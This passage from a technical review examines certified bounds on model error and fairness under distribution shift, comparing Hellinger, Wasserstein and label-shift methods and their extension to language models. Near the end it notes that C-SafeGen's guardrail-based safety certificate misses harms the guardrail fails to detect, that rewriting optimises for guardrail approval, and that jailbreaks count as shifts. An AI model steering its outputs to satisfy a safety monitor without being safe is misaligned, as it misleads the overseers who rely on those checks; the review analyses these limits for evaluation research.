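| Radius | Trained model, sensitive | Even model, sensitive | Trained model, general | Even model, general | No fairness condition |
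|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 14.8% | 27.4% | 26.6% | 26.1% |
| 0.2 | 24.3% | 14.8% | 41.4% | 40.7% | 39.4% |
| 0.3 | 29.7% | 14.8% | 55.9% | 55.3% | 53.7% |
| 0.4 | 34.9% | 14.8% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 14.8% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.8% |

The two models are easy to tell apart under sensitive shifting, but under general shifting the gap between them is at most 0.8 percentage points. This is because most of the bound under general shifting comes from the possibility of new or reweighted cases inside each subpopulation, which affects both models alike.

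The general certificates are also higher than the simpler bound at every radius. The fairness condition on Q can only lower the true worst case, so the excess must come from the computation, probably the rounding on the grid and perhaps an allowance for sampling error. On these figures, someone worried about general shifts in the Adult data would get a tighter bound by ignoring the fairness condition.

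Taturyan and colleagues give a general reason to expect such loose bounds. They consider shifts that change only the sizes of the groups and calculate how wide a ball must be to cover them. They measure its radius by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart distributions are. If half the training data come from each group, covering every population in which a group's share is between 10% and 90% requires a radius of 0.37. A ball that wide also contains distributions with badly corrupted features and labels, which sensitive shifting excludes.

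### Does a low certificate mean a fair model?

The certificate limits the average error over everyone, so models can have the same certificate even if their errors are distributed differently across subpopulations. The model in the invented example is wrong on 40% of A's positives and 5% of A's negatives. At radius 0.2, it has the same sensitive-shifting certificate as a model that is wrong on 19.4% of every subpopulation.

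The Adult comparison is a partial answer, since it holds overall error equal and the even model gets the better certificate, but this may not hold on other data. In the same invented population, a model that is wrong on 20% of A's negatives and 20% of B's positives, and never otherwise, has an average error of 14%. Its false positive and true positive rates each differ by 20 points between the groups. Moving to a fair distribution shrinks both of the subpopulations on which this biased model fails, so its certificate at radius 0.2 is about 11.5%, which is better than the 14% for an even model with the same average error.

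Kang and colleagues also write that their notion of fairness implies demographic parity and equalized odds, but their Proposition 1 supports this only under a stronger condition. If the error rate is at most ε in every subpopulation of a fair Q, both definitions hold to within ε. The false positive rate in each group is then between 0 and ε and the true positive rate between 1 − ε and 1, so neither can differ by more than ε between groups. Because the groups have the same base rates, their overall rates of positive prediction can't differ by more than ε either.

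Theorems 2 and 3 bound the average loss, not the loss in each subpopulation. In the first invented example, the model finds 60% of the positives in group A and 85% of those in group B. This gap of 25 points is larger than the certificate of 19.4%, so the certificate does not bound it. Proposition 1 applies to this model only with ε = 40%. Under sensitive shifting, equalized odds needs no certificate, because the rates within each subpopulation don't change and anyone with the original test data can measure them.

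The published experiments report only average losses, but Kang and colleagues note on their poster that the framework can also bound the difference in risk between groups. This difference seems more useful, and for two groups under sensitive shifting it is easier to compute. It equals Σ r_y·(E_{A,y} − E_{B,y}), which does not involve k, so the problem really is convex. In the example, group A's error is one point lower than group B's on the original data, but it could be up to 12.5 points higher at radius 0.2.

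Small subpopulations are a practical difficulty. Kang and colleagues use the same kind of sampling margin as Weber and colleagues, but they add one to each subpopulation's error rate and base its size on the number of cases in that subpopulation. They set the margins so that all the limits hold together with 90% confidence. With 1,000 test cases in the invented example, A has only 100 positives, and the limit on their error rate rises from 40% to 56%. With all the margins included, the certificate at radius 0.2 rises from 19.4% to more than 30%. The groups with the least data, which are often the ones an audit is meant to protect, contribute the most uncertainty per case.

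Kang and colleagues present their method as the first formal fairness certificate for a model's final predictions. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as certifying fairness. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), Giguere and colleagues had already computed high-confidence upper bounds on a model's unfairness in a new population, given its group sizes or a range for them. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022), Chen, Raab and colleagues bounded how much violations of group fairness can grow when the data shift. Yang Liu co-wrote both that paper and the one by Kang and colleagues. In *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi also bound the fairness gap itself, but their method keeps the subpopulations' sizes fixed and lets the cases within them change.

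In a statement on broader impact, Kang and colleagues write that the certificate can measure a model's fairness "regardless the target domain". This is hard to reconcile with their definition, in which the certified value depends on P, the radius and the kind of shift. They also warn that people may misread the certificate, and that it does not guarantee a fair prediction for every individual. Individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar predictions, needs a separate method. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) provides one, and includes a test of models trained on Californian data and applied to other American states.

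## What do these guarantees say about a system in use?

A certificate from Weber and colleagues supports a claim of this form:

If the data in use are within Hellinger distance ρ of P, then, with 99% confidence, the model's average loss on them is at most C.

The 99% accounts only for chance in which test cases were drawn from P. The calculation does not estimate how likely the data in use are to lie within ρ. For example, C is 21.1% at ρ = 0.1 for the model with an observed error of 10% on 50,000 test cases. A hospital that buys this model can rely on the 21.1% only if it knows that its own cases are within 0.1 of the seller's.

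### When counts are enough

If only the mix of labels has changed, the distance depends only on the label frequencies, which a hospital can often get from its records. It may know that 60% of the patients it scans turn out to be ill without knowing which scans are theirs. Its distance from the 50/50 clinic is then 0.07. The fairness certificate of Kang and colleagues needs the same kind of count for each combination of group and label. These counts have sampling error, which grows with the number of classes. With two classes and 10,000 cases the error is negligible, but with 1,000 classes the same number of cases would give an estimated distance of about 0.11 even if the mix had not changed.

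A hospital can't tell from label counts alone whether something else has also changed. Reducing each case to its label never increases the Hellinger distance, so the distance between the label frequencies is only a lower limit on the full distance. It can show that a hospital is outside the radius, but not that it is inside. A user who is sure that only the mix of labels has changed does better to work from the error on each label. For the hospital with 60% ill, this gives an error of 12.8%, while the certificate at the same distance allows up to 18.0%.

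In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues bound fairness gaps under a condition that can also be checked using counts. If a group's base rate changes by at most B and nothing else changes, its rate of positive predictions changes by at most B·|t − f|, where t and f are again the true and false positive rates. The gap between two groups can therefore grow by at most the sum of their two bounds.

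In the previous section's invented population, the model gives positive predictions to 16% of group A and 55% of group B, a gap of 39 points. The difference t − f is 0.55 in A and 0.75 in B. If each base rate can change by up to 5 points, the gap can reach 45.5 points, when A's base rate falls by 5 points and B's rises by 5. An accurate model has t − f close to 1, so its rate of positive predictions changes by nearly as much as the base rate does. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and the transfer of fairness guarantees, but it is specific to demographic parity, since equalized odds does not change under a label shift.

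They also have a bound for covariate shifts. If a group gets positive predictions at rate β, that rate can change by at most √(β(1 − β)·V), where V is the variance, over the old data, of the ratio of each input's new frequency to its old one. For a given V, the bound is largest when β is 50%. But V depends on the frequency of every possible input, so simple counts are no longer enough to calculate it.

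Chen and colleagues tried both bounds on about 1.6 million American census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. The share of high earners changed more than the inputs did within a state between 2014 and 2018, while the inputs changed more between states. On the scale of their statistical test, the shift between states was 0.255 for race and about 0.0001 for income. These scores are not Hellinger distances and do not convert into a radius. Neither shift met the assumptions exactly, but the label-shift bound stayed above the actual change over time and had the same order of magnitude. The covariate-shift bound on demographic parity was useful only for some decision thresholds.

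### When the inputs change

Under a covariate shift, the Hellinger distance depends only on the inputs, so in principle a user could estimate it from unlabelled data. Weber and colleagues call doing this in practice "largely an open problem" and treat it as separate from certification.

A user cannot show from a sample of practical size that the distance between P and Q is small without assuming something about the two distributions. Suppose P never produces exactly the same scan twice, and Q picks scans at random from an archive of a billion that all originally came from P. Q is then at distance 1 from P, as is any distribution over a finite list of cases. Yet a sample of 1,000 scans from the archive would contain a repeat only about once in 2,000 tries, and otherwise it would look just like a sample from P. The user can, however, detect a large distance from samples. If a program learns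 to tell new scans from old ones and is right 75% of the time on an even mixture, the distance is at least 0.37.

The distance may also be large when the change looks trivial. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose that these are independent Gaussian variables with a variance of 1, and that the mean of each moves by 0.1. For a single number,

1 − H² = exp(−0.1²/8) = 0.99875,

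which is a distance of only 0.035. For independent inputs these factors multiply, so for the whole picture 1 − H² is 0.99875 to the power of 3,072, or 0.021, and the distance is 0.99. At that distance the certified limit is above 99.9% even for a model that makes no errors under P. For a model with 10% error, about 920 such inputs are enough to make the certificate vacuous. Real pixel values are correlated, which would alter these figures, but a slight change across many pixels is just what one would expect from a new camera.

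The certificate copes better when most cases stay the same and a few are of a wholly new kind. If the new cases make up a share s of the data, the distance is √(1 − √(1 − s)), as in the Colored MNIST mixtures. A model with a 10% error rate could get all the new cases wrong, along with 10% of the others:

| Share of new cases | Hellinger distance | Certified limit on error | Highest possible error |
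|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 16.8% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 0.16 | 27.1% | 14.5% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| 25% | 0.37 | 56.0% | 32.5% |

The certified limit is so much higher because the ball of radius 0.23 also contains a distribution Q with no new cases, in which the model's old errors are 3.6 times as common. A user who can recognize the new cases, say because they come from a new scanner, would do better to count them and use the last column.

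The theorem uses only the loss, so it still holds if ρ limits the distance between the distributions of the loss under P and under Q, which may be far smaller than the distance between P and Q themselves. In the example of the shifted pixels, the distance between the loss distributions would be zero if the model ignored overall brightness. But observing the loss requires labels, and someone who has labels for the new data can average the losses directly.

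### Measuring how far the cases move

Ehyaei and colleagues reject Hellinger and related divergences for auditing fairness. They argue that these measures ignore how similar two inputs are and can fail when P and Q do not share the same possible cases. They use the Wasserstein distance instead. In the pixel example, this distance is 5.5, which is small compared with the typical distance of 78 between two random pictures.

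Their audit bounds the gap between groups for a classifier that compares a smooth score with a threshold and does not take the sensitive attribute as an input. They assume the score has a definite slope near the threshold and that the population is not tightly concentrated there. They also treat the recorded groups and labels as correct, so the audit does not allow either to change.

The simplest version lets every case move by up to δ. To widen the gap in favour of group A, an adversary moves members of A who are just below the threshold above it, and members of B who are just above the threshold below it. If the model accepts 40% of A and 45% of B, and another 6% of A lie within δ below the threshold while 5% of B lie within δ above it, A can go from 5 points behind to 6 points ahead. The result depends only on these four percentages. When the limit applies to the average movement, the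 adversary starts with the cases that change the gap most per unit of movement, so sorting the cases in that order gives the answer quickly. The hard part is finding each case's distance to the threshold, which requires access to the score function.

The possible increase in the gap depends heavily on whether anyone is close to the threshold. With a limit on the average squared movement and δ = 0.01, the increase scales with δ², which is 0.0001, if there is an empty margin on both sides of the threshold. Without that margin, it scales with δ^(2/3), which is about 0.046.

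Ehyaei and colleagues also prove that the worst-case gap around a large enough sample is, with high probability, at least the true gap in the population it came from. A Hellinger ball around a sample can't provide this guarantee for continuous data. They tested the guarantee on applications for home-equity credit. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew 1,000 applicants, trained a classifier and set δ to 0.01. The worst-case gap usually exceeded the gap on the full dataset. Since every sample came from that dataset, the experiment tests protection against an unlucky sample but not against a change of population.

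The condition is no easier to check than before. A Wasserstein radius has no meaning until someone decides how to compare changes in different features, for instance how many dollars of debt count as much as one month of credit history. Because of the infinite costs, a population in which group A's base rate is one percentage point higher lies outside every Wasserstein ball. The sensitive shifting of Kang and colleagues covers that change, so the two methods are better seen as complements.

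### Testing the data before trusting the model

Other work builds the check into the method. In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) give a program labelled training data and unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. The program either returns a model with a guarantee or returns no model. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the new inputs.

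The guarantee involves two quantities. One is opt, the lowest loss that any model in a chosen class achieves on the training data. The other is λ, the lowest total loss that a single model in the class achieves on the training data and the new data together. Let f be the model that achieves λ and h the model that the program returns. With the loss measured as root-mean-square error, the triangle inequality gives

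loss of h on new data ≤ loss of f on new data + difference between h and f on new data.

Measuring the difference between two models doesn't require labels. On the training data, the difference between h and f is at most the sum of their losses. If that difference is no larger on the new data, h's loss there is at most opt + λ, plus a small allowance. Because f is unknown, the program has to check that no such difference has grown. To do this, it represents the models as combinations of a set of features and compares the average products of those features in the two datasets.

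The quantity λ remains unchecked. Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that nobody can generally estimate it without labels from the new data. Suppose doctors revise the definition of a disease so that 30% of scans get the opposite label. The scans look the same as before, so they pass the test. Any f must be wrong about each of the relabeled scans either before or after the revision, so λ, measured in error rates, is at least 30%. The guarantee still holds, but it is weak, and the user has no way of knowing that. Even so, the user now has to trust only an assumption about labels, whereas the Hellinger certificate also requires trusting one about inputs.

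The older guarantee is also loose when the new data has the same distribution as the training data. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on 10% of cases, opt is 10% and λ is 20%, so the limit on error, opt + λ, is 30%. Stavropoulos removes opt by training h differently. For every f in the class, h must disagree with f on the new data no more often than f is wrong on the training data, apart from a small allowance. The error of h on the new data is at most its rate of disagreement with f plus the error of f there, so using the f that achieves λ gives a limit of about λ, or 20% here.

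These methods train their own model, whereas the 2022 certificates apply to an existing one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove fast running times for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, but their bounds for general networks grow very steeply with depth. Their program must accept when the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. It may refuse after any shift, even a harmless one, so a user whose data drift constantly could end up with no model.

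### Language models

In *C-RAG*, Bo Li and co-authors extended the Hellinger certificate to language models. Each answer gets a risk between 0 and 1, which in the experiments was one minus ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference answer. The "conformal generation risk" is an upper confidence limit on the average risk, computed from a calibration set of prompts with known answers. With 1,000 calibration prompts, an observed average risk of 0.30 and 90% confidence, the limit is about 0.33.

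To allow for a shift, they raise the observed average to a slightly loosened form of the limit in Theorem 2.2. They then add margins for sampling error and apply the confidence limit to the result. If the risks in this example have a standard deviation of 0.15, a radius of 0.2 raises the average from 30% to 43.6%, and the final limit is about 61%. More of the increase comes from the allowances for sampling error than from the shift.

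The inequalities behind the guarantee limit the average risk across answers, although the guarantee as printed seems to cover each individual answer. If 30% of answers are completely wrong and the rest are perfect, the average risk is within the 33% limit, but each wrong answer exceeds it. According to the appendix, answers with excessive risk can still occur.

The experiments used Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, on four tasks such as writing subject lines for emails. The limits stayed above the observed risks, rose roughly linearly with the radius, and remained non-trivial up to a radius of 0.2. The researchers created the shifts by reweighting existing samples, so they knew the distances. For real use, they recommend calibrating on prompts from the same source as the users' prompts, or a similar one, and note that this may mean collecting live queries because users' prompts change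 over time.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), a later method from Li's group, applies the same confidence limit to safety. A guardrail model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, checks a language model's output claim by claim, and the language model rewrites the claims that fail. The risk in the theorem is one minus the guardrail's score for "safe". If the guardrail fails to detect a kind of harm, the certificate doesn't account for it either, and the rewriting selects for text that the guardrail scores as safe. The main theorems include no radius for shifts, although a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) is a shift almost by definition.

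*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), on language models that call software tools, and *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), on reasoning problems, both account for shifts by adding the total variation distance to the certified risk. For a 10% error rate, if the user knows only that the shift is within a Hellinger radius of 0.1, this method gives a bound of 24.1%, which is looser than the 20.0% from Weber and colleagues. If the shift consists of 10% new cases, the method gives 20%, much tighter than their 36%. The user still has to know the distance, and *Beyond Aggregate Risk* describes its own bound as "not a distribution-free certificate for shifted data". Recalibrating on labelled cases from the new source removes the added term.

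*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tests how real shifts affect a method that lets a model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. The threshold is chosen to keep the error among the remaining answers under a target. When Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, the error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold from feedback did not fix these failures, though it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data drifted gradually. A stricter monitor that was given the correct answer to every question certified none of the 16.

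In these transfers the model's overall error on the new data was above the target, so the model could meet the target only by abstaining. If a model is wrong 24% of the time and the target is 10%, it must decline at least (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 15.6%, of the questions, even if its confidence scores rank the answers perfectly. Kotte therefore recommends measuring the error before choosing a bound and checking again after a shift.

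In his 2025 talk on certified trustworthiness, Linyi Li argued that research on language models lacks an agreed, simplified problem like the one that drove progress on images, where certified methods now guarantee over 93% accuracy on MNIST against small changes to the pixels. In the problem he proposed, an adversary can add, remove or modify up to ε% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a detailed prompt, and the attitude of the model's response must not change.

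Anyone can check this condition for a given pair of prompts by counting the edits. But each certificate covers only one input, and most users write their own prompts instead of editing a known one. The guarantee would also be hard to compute. In a prompt of 200 tokens with ε = 5%, there are about 10⁶³ ways to replace ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, too many to check individually, so a proof has to use the model's structure. Li suggested limiting how strongly attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, can respond to a change in its input. That requires redesigning the model, which the black-box certificates of 2022 were meant to avoid.
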